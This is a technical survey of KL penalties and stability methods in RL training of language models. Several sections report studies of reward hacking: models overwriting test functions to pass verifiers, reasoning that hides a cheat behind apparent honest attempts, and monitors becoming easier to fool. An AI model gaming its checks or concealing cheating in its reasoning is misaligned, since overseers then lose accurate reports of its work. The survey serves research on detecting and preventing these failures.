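The three cheats also appear in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), and UK AISI notes that they had existed in Anthropic's real training environments, so such loopholes do reach production. But it is not publicly known whether the leading companies train with a KL penalty, so cheating by their released models is not evidence about the effect of β.

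A much stronger penalty can hold a policy to its starting mixture of honest solutions and cheats, whether or not that is desirable. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way*, training had replaced some cheats with honest solutions, making cheats about 10 percentage points rarer than they were among the base model's accepted responses. Raising β to 0.3 brought the old mixture back, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. The same penalty would help in a setting where training makes cheats more common, but a team that chooses β in advance usually won't know which setting it is in.

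Where the KL penalty applies may matter more than how strong it is. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes applying it only to the prompt. A language model computes next-token probabilities for the prompt as well as for its response, and this penalty keeps only the prompt probabilities close to the reference model's. Across three tasks, standard training led to cheating rates of up to 100 per cent, while the new penalty kept them below 3 per cent with equal or better accuracy. Copying a model's internal activations on the prompt into another model could also transfer or reduce the cheating. This suggests that cheating depends partly on how training changes the model's representation of the task. If so, a penalty on the response restricts a lot of harmless change to prevent a small amount of harmful change.

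Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one on the size of the gradient. In their objective, γ sets the strength of the new penalty, J is the average reward and φ stands for the model's weights:

J(φ) − γ ‖∇J(φ)‖²

The idea behind penalizing large gradients is that some cheats earn reward only within a narrow range of policies. If a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it has one exact format, a small change to the policy loses the reward, so the gradient nearby is large. The penalty steers training towards policies whose reward survives small changes. In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters learned school mathematics using rewards from a language-model judge that knew the correct answers. True accuracy kept improving with the penalty, but without it the gradient grew sharply as the model learned to fool the judge, and accuracy collapsed. The gradient penalty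 also did better than a KL penalty, and with rule-based rewards it kept the model from focusing too much on format.

The theory assumes continuous actions and does not rule out a cheat on a broad reward plateau. Overwriting a test function may be such a cheat, because it works whatever the rest of the program contains. A result obtained with a format-sensitive judge therefore may not apply to a loophole in test code.

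### Correcting the reward instead

Most of the work on these loopholes is about detecting cheating and changing its reward. *Steering RL Training* compared two methods. One subtracts the reward for correctness when a monitor flags a response as cheating, and the other drops flagged responses from the update. With a perfect monitor, cheating was close to zero under the first method and 0.9 per cent under the second. Both versions solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. But the monitor needed the results of the real tests for each response.

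Imperfect monitors gave less reliable protection. One run used a monitor with a simulated accuracy of 90 per cent. An undetected cheat earned 3.5 points, and a detected one still earned 0.5 for correct formatting. The average reward for cheating was therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An honest but wrong answer earned 0.5, so the update still favoured cheating. Subtracting 4 points instead of 3 would have lowered the average to −0.1, at the risk of mistakenly punishing a larger number of honest answers.

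Monitors can also become easier to fool as training goes on. In runs where cheating broke out, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to end. In one such run, the responses grew unusually long, and the language-model judge was worse at assessing long responses. The runs were too few to establish that the policy had learned to evade the monitor.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) later used the same kind of environment. Correct solutions and cheats earn the same test reward, and no length penalty or other incentive favours cheating. Under these conditions, a KL penalty should preserve the original proportions of correct solutions and cheats, so the environment would suit a comparison of several values of β.

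In *Countdown-Code* (2026), all the remedies kept cheating below 20 per cent, but only two also preserved true performance. One applied a fixed deduction for detected cheating, and the other removed cheating examples from the data used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. With clean data, cheating stayed near zero throughout the run. Clean data also matters for the KL penalty, which would otherwise pull the model towards a reference model that has learned to cheat.

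### Labels that are wrong at random

A verifier can also be faulty because the stored answer is wrong. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides these wrong labels into two kinds. An inactive label is one the policy never produces, so every response gets zero reward and the policy learns nothing from the problem. An active label is one the policy sometimes produces, so training rewards the mistake.

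They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems after replacing some of the labels with strings that the model was unlikely to write. The untrained model averaged 24.8 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks. Training raised this to 44.5 per cent with 10 per cent of the labels wrong, 38.7 with 30 per cent wrong, and 36.1 with half wrong. These inactive labels are the less harmful kind of wrong label, but they still removed a good part of the gain.

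For active labels, they derive a threshold below which correct answers should still become more likely, even on the mislabelled problems:

ρ_c = γ G_c / ( γ G_c + G_n )

Here ρ is the share of wrong labels and ρ_c is its critical value. G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and γ measures how much learning on a correctly labelled problem helps on a mislabelled one. If the advantages are equally large and γ is 1, the model can tolerate up to half the labels being wrong. If γ is 0.25, the limit is 20 per cent. The result also assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label.

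β does not appear in this threshold. What protects the model is that lessons from good labels carry over to problems with bad ones. Random errors have no such advantage, because a wrong answer to one problem is seldom the wrong answer to the next. A loophole in the test code reverses this, since the cheat is what carries over. The percentage of wrong rewards is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Many unrelated errors may only slow learning, while a single repeated one can take over the policy.

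In an experiment with half the labels wrong, the model's most frequent answers improved at a similar rate on correctly and incorrectly labelled problems early in training. Later, the mislabelled problems fell behind. Yang and colleagues use the early period to correct the labels, replacing a stored label when one answer becomes steadily more common and remains the most frequent. With half the labels inactive, this raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9 per cent, slightly above the score with only 10 per cent wrong. With active labels, the average gain was 3.9 points across the noise levels they tried. Because the method relies on the majority answer, it would probably reinforce a mistake that most responses shared.

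### Confidence as the reward

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested a reward that is flawed by design because it depends on a model's confidence in its own output and not on whether its programs work. They tried four measures of confidence, with β at 0 and at 0.005. Self-certainty rewards next-token distributions that are far from uniform, token entropy rewards low randomness at each position, trajectory entropy rewards a high average log-probability for the chosen tokens, and probability disparity rewards a large gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens.

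The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model at the end of each run. Accuracy is measured on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. For comparison, GRPO with real tests reached 15.4 per cent, with responses of about 5,300 tokens.

| Reward | Accuracy, β = 0 | Accuracy, β = 0.005 | Response length, β = 0 | Response length, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 9.3% | 13.0% | 607 tokens | about 1,460 |
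| Token entropy | 13.9% | 12.7% | about 8,100 | about 1,040 |
| Trajectory entropy | 13.9% | 14.2% | about 8,000 | about 1,170 |
| Probability disparity | 13.3% | 14.1% | about 8,180 | about 1,170 |

The largest difference is for self-certainty, but it compares step 200 of the run without the penalty to step 80 of the run with the penalty, so the difference in training length may explain part of it. The other differences are about a point or less on a test of 279 problems. Early in training, the model wrote more than 7,000 tokens per response, and all eight runs ended with responses that were either very short or filled the 8,192-token limit.

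Jin and colleagues report that the penalty prevented the second kind of collapse for two of the rewards. But by step 100, responses in all the unpenalized runs had also shrunk to between 731 and 1,049 tokens, and in three of those runs they later grew to the limit. A penalized run that ended early could have stopped before this growth began. Results were similar for a 7-billion-parameter model, where the penalty slowed the loss of randomness but had little effect on final accuracy.

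A short calculation shows why such a small β could not have prevented collapse for at least one of these rewards. Under trajectory entropy, a response y of T tokens earns log π(y) / T. If the penalty is also averaged over tokens, as in GRPO, the objective is the average over responses of

[ (1 − β) log π(y) + β log π_ref(y) ] / T

For any β below 1, this is highest when the policy gives all its probability to one response, because the first term rewards concentration more than the penalty discourages it. The best policy always gives the response with the highest average log-probability per token under the reference. That could be a very short answer, or a long one that repeats itself until each next token is easy to predict. The calculation leaves out reward standardization, which would weaken the penalty further once the differences between rewards became small.

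Performance did not always fall in larger models. Qwen3-4B, trained with self-certainty as the reward and no KL penalty, scored 41.5 per cent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6 per cent for GRPO with real tests. So an unreliable reward can still work without the penalty if the model's confidence tracks correctness. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, though, random rewards did better than all four confidence measures on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems.

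### Readable and honest reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer doesn't reward reasoning for being readable. With β = 0, nothing in the objective keeps the reasoning in the starting model's style either, so it could drift into private shorthand or a mixture of languages. UK AISI gives legibility as one reason to keep a KL penalty, but its comparison measured whether the reasoning matched what the model went on to do, not whether people could read it. A small penalty doesn't guarantee legibility. DeepSeek found R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read and prone to mixing languages, although it was trained with β = 0.001. The reference model in that run changed every 400 steps, which would have allowed the style to drift. Neither case isolates the effect of β on legibility.

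In the UK AISI runs, the KL penalty made reasoning less faithful. Olmo usually wrote about the cheat before using it when trained without the penalty, but with the penalty it more often wrote as if it were trying to solve the problem and then submitted a cheat. The penalty raised the share of Qwen's reasoning that was unfaithful in this way from about 70 per cent to almost all of it. The KL term made up only 2 to 3 per cent of the total loss.

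Golechha and colleagues think the KL penalty suppresses mentions of cheating in the model's written reasoning. Once a model can cheat without planning it in writing, writing the plan brings no extra reward, so the penalty pulls the reasoning back to the reference model's usual style, in which it attempts the task honestly. When a cheat is hard enough to need written planning, they expect the reward to keep the plan in the written reasoning.

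The form of the penalty may be partly responsible for hiding the cheating. Suppose the reference openly plans a cheat in 1 per cent of its responses and carries out half of those plans, but cheats only once in 10,000 attempts after honest reasoning. Open cheats are then about 50 times as common as silent ones, and a penalty on the whole response would preserve that ratio in the best policy. The UK AISI runs put the penalty in the loss, as GRPO does, where it acts on each token separately. It discourages the unusual words of the plan but does not account for how much more likely those words make the later cheat under the reference. If this explanation is right, a penalty in the reward that covers the whole response would do less to hide the cheating.

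Two changes made the reasoning more faithful. Applying the penalty to the final code but not the reasoning roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Subtracting 0.5 points whenever a language-model judge found a mismatch made almost all of the reasoning faithful, though the model still cheated. The team is unsure whether training against such a judge is wise, since a model could learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more honest.

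Models that cheated with faithful reasoning behaved badly about three times as often on separate tests of misalignment as those that cheated silently. The team suggests that a model that spells out its cheating may learn the bad behaviour more deeply. In this set-up, dropping the KL penalty made cheating easier for a monitor to catch but produced a model that behaved worse elsewhere.

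## What long agent training runs use in place of the penalty

Ivison and colleagues report that their terminal agent cheated in a few cases, but that instability was a bigger problem during training and runs often collapsed after 300 steps. The instability grew once an attempt went past ten turns, where a turn is one message from the model with any commands it contains. It did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than five turns. Lambert, a co-author, argues that long agent runs now fail mainly because the policy drifts from the sampler, the copy that generates its training data, rather than from the starting model. The KL penalty does not measure distance from the sampler, so agent recipes use other methods to limit that drift.

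### Old weights and mismatched arithmetic

A model solving a mathematics problem writes its response in one go, while a terminal agent writes a command, waits for the output and writes again, up to 64 times in Ivison and colleagues' runs. Some attempts take much longer than others, and processors would sit idle if the trainer waited for the slowest. Many systems therefore train asynchronously. The sampler keeps generating attempts while the trainer updates the policy and sends it new weights at intervals.

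In a long agent training run, an attempt can begin under one version of the model and end under a later one. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report for a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, says that keeping every old version to recompute its probabilities would be infeasible. The GLM-5 team instead records which versions generated each attempt and discards the attempt if the oldest version is too many updates behind the current one.

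The sampler and the trainer can also assign different probabilities to the same token when their weights are identical. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and fast inference software orders its additions for speed. The order can also change with the number of requests the sampler handles at once. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which the sampler's most probable next token after "The problem states" was "that", while the trainer's was a colon with a line break.

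To measure the effect of rounding differences between the sampler and the trainer, the researchers built VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method without clipping. With vLLM, a widely used sampler, the validation score on AIME 2024 reached 0.293 and then fell to 0.067. With VeXact, it rose to 0.534. Only the sampler differed between the runs, so rounding differences alone can ruin training.

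### How small differences add up

If the trainer assigns each sampled token a log-probability 0.001 nats lower than the sampler's, the gap after 1,000 tokens is 1 nat, which makes the response 2.7 times less likely under the trainer than under the sampler. After 10,000 tokens the gap is 10 nats, and the factor is about 22,000.

Random errors partly cancel, so they add up more slowly than a constant bias would. If they have a standard deviation of 0.01 nats per token and no bias, the total has a standard deviation of 1 nat after 10,000 tokens. At 65,536 tokens, the limit in Ivison and colleagues' runs, it is about 2.6 nats, or a factor of about 13 in probability.

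Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result about policy updates. The trainer estimates how much an update will improve the average reward by adding up the effects of single tokens. For a response of T tokens, the true improvement can fall short of this estimate by at most

2 ξ T (T − 1) D²

Here ξ is the largest absolute reward, and D is the largest total variation distance between the sampler's and the trainer's next-token distributions. Total variation is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. If ξ is 1 and D is 0.001, the possible shortfall is 0.02 points for 100 tokens and 2 points for 1,000. With rewards of 0 and 1, no update can gain more than 1 point, so a possible shortfall of 2 points makes the guarantee useless. The bound describes the worst case, and most training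 does much better, but it shows why a tolerance that suits short answers may not suit agents.

### Truncated importance weights

The standard correction for such data is the importance weight. For a token that an older version sampled, it splits into two factors:

π_new^train / π_old^sampler = ( π_new^train / π_old^train ) × ( π_old^train / π_old^sampler )

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the factors on the right the update ratio and the mismatch ratio. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.10, the trainer gave it 0.05 with the same weights, and an update has since raised that to 0.055. The update ratio is 1.1 and the mismatch ratio is 0.5. Clipping usually acts on the update ratio alone, so it would not take effect here.

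Multiplying all the token ratios would correct for the whole response, but over thousands of tokens the products vary so much that a few responses would dominate the batch. Most systems therefore correct each token separately. This leaves an error, because each weight adjusts for the probability of its own token but not for the probability of the text before it.

Truncation also limits the weight of any single token. The token's loss is multiplied by min(c, τ), where c is the mismatch ratio and τ is the cap. If the sampler gave a token probability 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.01, a cap of 2 reduces its weight from 10 to 2. The token still contributes, but less than it would under an exact correction.

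The evidence on truncation conflicts. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100 per cent accuracy. Methods that truncated the weights collapsed earlier than the same methods without truncation. The researchers suspect that truncation mostly affects rare tokens, whose ratios vary most, and so biases training against them.

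The VeXact team ran the same kind of test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found truncation helpful, but they combined it with a rule that discards any response whose mismatch, summed over all tokens, exceeds a threshold. This combination tracked their exact sampler closely. The two findings are compatible if truncation works only after the worst responses are removed, though neither group tested that directly.

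### Masking by probability ratio

A mask removes a token from the update. GLM-5's training on mathematics, science and code uses a mask called IcePop. If a token's mismatch ratio is between 0.5 and 2, the token keeps that ratio as its weight, and otherwise its weight is zero. In the report, β is this upper bound, not a KL coefficient. The GLM-5 team removed the KL penalty that the original IcePop included.

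According to Lambert, the Kimi models from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, use a similar mask with an interval on the logarithm of the ratio. This is equivalent to an interval on the ratio itself. For example, a logarithm between −0.69 and 0.69 corresponds to a ratio between about 0.5 and 2.

For agents, the GLM-5 team uses a simpler rule. It compares the probability of each token under the current policy with the probability the sampler recorded when it wrote the token, so the trainer doesn't need old versions of the policy. If the ratio of the two falls outside a set interval, the trainer leaves the token out of the update.

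This rule also blocks some useful corrections. Suppose a token's probability has risen from 0.10 under the sampler to 0.20 under the policy, and its advantage is negative. The update would lower the probability and bring the two models closer. Ordinary clipping would allow this update, but the mask removes it.

### DPPO and the amount of probability moved

Probability ratios can be a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Qi and colleagues compare a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The first token's ratio is 100, far outside any usual limit, though its probability has risen by less than 1 percentage point. The second token's ratio is 0.81, just inside a lower limit of 0.8, though its probability has fallen by 19 percentage points.

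Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), replaces the ratio with an estimate of total variation. The exact value requires the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary under both models, which takes too much memory. The simplest version treats the choice at each position as the sampled token against everything else:

D = | π_sampler(token) − π(token) |

DPPO masks a token only if D is above a threshold and the update would push the policy further from the sampler. An update does this when the advantage is positive and the policy already gives the token a higher probability than the sampler does, or when the advantage is negative and the policy's probability is already lower.

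The table shows what each method does when the sampler and the trainer compute different token probabilities from identical weights. The cap and threshold values are examples.

| Sampler's probability | Trainer's probability | Truncation with a cap of 2 | IcePop, 0.5 to 2 | DPPO, threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | Weight 2 instead of 100 | Removed | Kept |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | Weight 0.81 | Weight 0.81 | Removed if the advantage is negative |
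| 0.30 | 0.12 | Weight 0.4 | Removed | Removed if the advantage is negative |

The estimate can miss changes in the probabilities of tokens that weren't sampled. If the sampled token keeps a probability of 0.5 while the remaining probability moves to entirely different tokens, D is zero but the true total variation is 0.5. Qi and colleagues also tried a version that tracks the 20 most probable tokens, and it performed about the same.

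In the test on 1,460 problems, DPPO stayed stable and reached nearly perfect reward. Training with importance weights and no limit on the updates collapsed, even with a small learning rate. To find the cause, Qi and colleagues added the weakest mask that would prevent the collapse. The mask only had to block updates on wrong responses where the policy had already lowered the token's probability by 0.5 or more. These made up at most 0.5 per cent of updates. The researchers suggest that heavily punishing a token to which the model assigns high probability damages what it has learned.

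They also found that the limit has to be measured relative to the sampler's own probabilities. When they instead used probabilities that the trainer had recomputed for the old weights, as is common, the mismatch grew and training collapsed. Using the sampler's recorded values also avoids this recomputation, which they estimated at about 25 per cent of the training cost.

DPPO applies the same threshold at every position. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this is a problem because a change early in a response affects every token after it, and small changes accumulate. Its method, CPPO, tightens the limit as the text so far drifts from what the policy would have written. This is closer to Cohen and colleagues' advice to monitor a response's total divergence, although CPPO measures divergence from the sampler.

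### Removing the mismatch

Another approach is to make the sampler and the trainer agree. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including a 16-bit number format with finer rounding. Some large models route each token through a few of many specialized subnetworks, called experts, and a rounding difference can change which experts process the token. Recording the sampler's choice of experts and repeating it in the trainer removes that source of disagreement.

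GLM-5 had a similar problem with a component that selects which 2,048 earlier positions the model attends to. Fast selection routines could return different results for the same input. When training used them, performance fell drastically within a few steps and entropy dropped sharply. Switching to a slightly slower routine that always gives the same result fixed this. So a sudden loss of entropy in a run with β = 0 is not by itself evidence that the run needed a KL penalty.

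*Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes old model weights from mismatched arithmetic. Its method, REINFORCE Zero, uses matching arithmetic in the sampler and the trainer, and corrects for the old model weights with plain importance weights, without clipping or masks. Training was stable for 20,000 updates, and a tool-using agent learned from data generated by a model 64 versions old. Ivison and colleagues allowed a lag of at most four steps.

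This result qualifies Qi and colleagues' conclusion that stable training always requires a limit on each update. Their runs without the limit used mismatched software and collapsed, and the mismatch may be the main reason the limit was necessary.

It is unclear how much exact agreement slows training. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call it impractical because of the loss of sampling speed, while Shen and colleagues report a loss of 8.7 per cent on one DeepSeek model. Marek and Ryabinin instead correct the gradient. They trace the instability to a small bias that points the same way at every step. Let s again be the gradient of a token's log-probability and A its advantage. At any position, the average update over the sampler's tokens is

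E[ A · s ] = Cov( A, s ) + E[ A ] · E[ s ]

The covariance reflects which tokens earn reward. If the sampler matches the policy, E[s] is zero and the last term disappears. Otherwise, that term pushes the weights in a direction unrelated to which tokens did better. Score centering removes the term by subtracting the sampler's average s. It matched or beat importance weights on models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters whose samplers used low-precision numbers.

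### Small steps and long distances

None of these methods limits how far the policy moves from its starting model. Truncation just reduces the weight of some tokens. IcePop's mask compares two programs running the same weights, so it tests only whether a sample is reliable. GLM-5's reasoning stage also used clipping, but it trained only on fresh data, where clipping has little effect.

DPPO limits the size of each step, but it measures each step from the sampler's new weights, so permitted steps add up as they do under clipping. With a threshold of 0.1, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.91 in nine batches.

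These methods do not protect against a cheat the policy has already learned. If the sampler and the trainer both assign a probability near 1 to code that replaces a test function, the ratio is near 1 and D is near zero, so the update passes every filter. A KL penalty towards the starting model would still penalise this behaviour for departing from that model, but at the coefficients common in reasoning recipes, the penalty would be too small to stop it.

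A KL penalty can't replace these methods either. Its value depends only on the policy and the reference, so it would be the same whether the sampler was exact or badly wrong. It may still reduce the damage by slowing changes to the policy. That is consistent with Shah and colleagues' experiments with old data, in which even a faulty penalty kept training stable.

Even a KL divergence measured from the old policy can miss an error in the sampler. VeXact also reports a GRPO run in which the trainer recomputed the old probabilities. Reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, but the estimated divergence stayed almost flat because it compared two sets of trainer probabilities, and the error was in the sampler.

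Using the sampler's recorded probabilities prevented a complete collapse in that experiment, but reward still fell to about 0.4, compared with around 0.93 with the exact sampler. The team thinks the optimizer was improving the model as the trainer computed it, and that some of the improvement did not carry over to the sampler. In a separate check, 17.3 per cent of tokens changed probability in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none with the exact sampler.

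### A small penalty in terminal training

Ivison and colleagues are among the few who have tried a KL penalty in long agent training and reported the result. Their final recipe omits the penalty (β = 0) and uses DPPO with a threshold of 0.1. Each batch contains 8 tasks with 32 attempts at each.

Three changes reportedly made training more stable. Training seemed to collapse less severely with DPPO than with GRPO, and it was more stable with groups of 32 attempts than with groups of 8. The third change was to compute the model's output layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities, with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. For Qwen 3.5, this greatly reduced the largest gaps between the sampler and the trainer. Qwen 3 had no such large gaps even without the change, yet its training was also unstable, so the output layer can't have been the only cause of instability.

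The first version of their paper, from June 2026, also reports a trial of a small KL penalty, which "did reduce the severity of training collapse" but led to lower overall reward than training without it. In the lecture, Lambert gives this result as the reason for choosing β = 0. The paper describes the trial in one sentence and doesn't give the coefficient, so it is hard to say how strong a penalty the team rejected.

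The choice made sense given how the team selected its models. They evaluated the policy every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best score on a terminal benchmark. If a run collapsed at step 400, they could still use the checkpoint from step 300, so a higher peak mattered much more to them than a softer collapse. The same trade-off could favour the penalty for a company that plans to train for thousands of steps.

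Lower training reward also doesn't necessarily mean a worse agent. The June version used the original tasks, most of which had verifiers that a model could pass without completing the task. Some of the extra reward at β = 0 may have come from exploiting those verifiers, and only a comparison on repaired tasks or an outside benchmark could show how much.

The unpenalized training did not obviously damage other abilities. The 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose from 44.0 to 53.5 per cent, and its score on AIME problems, with access to a terminal, rose from 73.3 to 91.1. Both tasks suit an agent that writes and runs code, so the scores are weak evidence about abilities further from the training, such as translation or conversation.

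### Specialist teachers

A KL term has returned in a different part of training, in a recipe that Lambert (2026) describes in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* as multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers first fine-tune a general model on example answers. They then train copies of it to specialize in areas such as mathematics, coding or tool use. A single student model learns from all the specialists and becomes the released model. Lambert credits Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash with introducing the method and lists DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models that have used it since.

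"On-policy" means that the student learns from its own text. It writes a response, and a teacher computes how probable each token would have been if the teacher had written it. GLM-5 uses the same technique as its last training stage, with the final checkpoints of its own earlier stages as teachers. The advantage of each token is

A = log( π_teacher / π_student )

Each token's advantage is the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. If the teacher gives a token 0.4 and the student gives it 0.1, the advantage is +1.39; if the teacher gives it 0.02 and the student 0.2, it is −2.30. This is the log-ratio estimator, k1, used as a reward with the teacher in place of the reference. On fresh samples, its average gradient reduces the reverse KL from the teacher at each token. This KL term is the only reward. GLM-5 needs only one response per prompt because the teacher's probabilities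 replace the comparison within a group.

Whether this is conservative depends on the teacher. GLM-5's teachers are earlier versions of the same model, used to recover skills lost in later stages. This is close to the old use of the penalty, except that the reference varies with the prompt. A student that has become worse at science questions can relearn that skill from the checkpoint that was good at them, without losing what it has since learned about conversation.

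A specialist is a different kind of reference because the student has never behaved like it. Suppose the student starts as a general model that solves 20 per cent of a set of problems, and the specialist solves 99 per cent. To match the specialist's success rate, the student has to move at least 1.5 nats from where it started. Distillation requires this movement, for which the old penalty would have subtracted reward.

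Distillation removes the verifier from the final stage, so the student can't discover new ways to exploit it, but the student can still learn the exploits the specialists already found. If a coding specialist has learned to overwrite the tests, a student that imitates it perfectly will overwrite them just as often. Any restraint on the student therefore has to come from the specialists' training, including their KL coefficient β and the quality of their verifiers.

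As with the usual penalty, a student can stay close to its teacher while dropping one of the teacher's methods. If the student produces text the teacher never would, the teacher has to score text unlike its training data, much as a reward model does when a policy has moved too far. Starting the student and all the specialists from the same model probably reduces this risk, because their outputs are similar at first.

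## What practitioners' choices say about trust in conservative optimization

Teams can set the KL coefficient β to zero for different reasons. One may believe that no policy can fool its verifier, so a KL penalty has nothing to guard against. Another may believe that a policy might well fool the verifier and that a KL penalty wouldn't stop it. A third may be short of memory or have copied a configuration file. A single value of β is therefore weak evidence about trust in conservative optimization, which limits how far training can move a model from a trusted start to guard against errors in the reward. Comparing the β values that the same team chooses for different rewards is more informative.

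### What each explanation predicts

| Possible main reason for a low or zero β | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Trust in verifiers | The same team keeps a penalty for learned reward models and for checks it knows to be weak |
| Distrust of the KL penalty | β is low with learned reward models too, and some other guard replaces it |
| Cost and convenience | β is exactly zero, because a tiny β requires the same reference model as a large one |
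| Competition on benchmarks | Teams choose β by the score on the target task and rarely test other abilities |
| Copying | The same few values recur whatever the reward |
| Reliance on other safeguards | Teams that drop the penalty put work into better tests, monitors or other limits |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same team. They are hard to tell apart in mathematics, which has both the most dependable checkers and some of the most closely watched benchmarks, so nearly every explanation predicts a low β there.

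If practitioners set β = 0 mainly to save memory, KL penalties should be more common in LoRA training than in full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the trainer can recover the reference model by switching off the small added matrices, so the penalty takes up almost no extra memory. Nobody seems to have checked whether penalties are more common there.

### Different penalties for different rewards

Zhang, Chen and colleagues provide the clearest case, a number puzzle on which they trained the same small model with two kinds of reward. With the exact checker, they saw no need for a KL penalty. With the learned reward model, they kept the policy near the reference by restricting its choice of tokens instead of using a KL penalty. So they trusted the checker. When the reward was unreliable, they still saw value in staying close to the reference, but doubted that a KL penalty was the way to do it.

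DeepSeek cut the KL coefficient β sharply when it moved from a learned reward model to rules, but the cut may not reflect greater trust in the reward. R1-Zero was also a much longer run, and DeepSeek's stated reason was the balance between exploration and stability, which is a separate concern.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* is more useful because it combined several kinds of reward in one training stage. For reasoning and agent tasks, the team used rule-based outcome rewards, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, it used a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt. The team reports that different domains "benefit from varying strengths of KL regularization", and that a weak penalty or none can give better results in domains such as mathematics.

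A weak penalty for mathematics is roughly what trust in verifiers predicts, but the paper's stated reason is performance, and a team that cared only about scores would have given the same reason. The paper gives no value of β for any domain. It also mentions only mathematics, although rules scored the agent tasks too, and those should also have had a weak penalty if trust were the explanation. The reference model may matter as much as the reward, because moving away from it puts more existing ability at risk in a model that already chats well than in one that is still learning to solve competition problems.

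Proofs would better test whether the choice of β depends on the reward or the subject, because they are mathematics but a program that compares final answers can't score them. For an experimental variant called Speciale, DeepSeek added proof data and a reward method from another of its projects, DeepSeekMath-V2. If the team had raised β for proofs and kept it low for numerical answers, that would suggest the choice depends on the reward. The paper doesn't report how the team set β for either.

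Two projects that Lambert worked on suggest that trust in verifiers is not the main reason for dropping the KL penalty. Both Tulu 3 and Ivison and colleagues' terminal agent learned from verifiable rewards, but the Tulu team kept a substantial penalty in its largest run and the terminal team used none. If verifier reliability had decided the choice, the terminal team should have kept the penalty and the Tulu team should have dropped it, since most of the terminal tasks turned out to have weak verifiers. After learning this, Ivison and colleagues repaired the tasks and left the penalty's coefficient, β, at zero.

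What each team had to protect explains the difference better. The Tulu team was finishing a general chat model, while the terminal team wanted a good terminal agent. This is only one comparison, between projects that were about a year and a half apart and used different algorithms. Still, the terminal team responded to bad rewards by correcting them, which fits a team relying on other safeguards much better than one confident in its verifiers.

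Doubts about the penalty also predate verifiers. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers suspected that they didn't need the penalty, even though they saw clear overoptimization of their learned reward model, which they proposed to fix with fresh comparison data. This is consistent with distrusting the penalty while taking errors in the reward seriously. But some later distrust may come from faulty code, because Shah and colleagues found that versions of the penalty with a correct gradient did better than the common version.

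### How zero became a default

Many people train with β = 0 without having chosen it. The GRPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library has used that value by default since at least version 0.22.1, and the history of the change is partly public.

In February 2025, ingambe (2025) submitted *GRPO*, a code change to TRL. It was meant to save memory by not loading the reference model when a user had set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to zero. Quentin Gallouédec, who had contributed the GRPO trainer, asked for evidence that training without the penalty worked. ingambe offered a 15-minute run that rewarded a model for writing about 20 characters. Gallouédec replied that the reward was bound to rise and that the penalty was there for "stability, safety, and generalization". He wanted a long run on a real dataset, with attention to the model's outputs rather than its reward.

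ingambe then trained a half-billion-parameter model on mathematics and said that larger experiments were out of reach. The case for the option was that clipping and a tighter limit on gradient size also prevent abrupt changes, and that the default coefficient was so low that the penalty might not be worth a second model in memory. Another maintainer thought the option could be useful when training data is limited and the policy is unlikely to move far. The team merged the change on 18 February.

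This was a reasonable standard of evidence for adding an option, since the option changed nothing for anyone who left β above zero. But ten days later, a user of the library reported exploding gradients in runs with β = 0 and said that raising β to 0.001 had been enough to stop them. The user proposed a warning that long runs with β = 0 might be unstable, and Gallouédec agreed.

Zero later became the default for β, the KL coefficient. Hugging Face's current *GRPO Trainer* documentation explains that recent studies "have shown that the KL divergence term is not essential for training with GRPO" and that leaving it out has become common practice. The *TRL documentation* for version 0.22.1 uses the same wording. The current entry for β mentions the savings in memory and time but has no warning about long runs.

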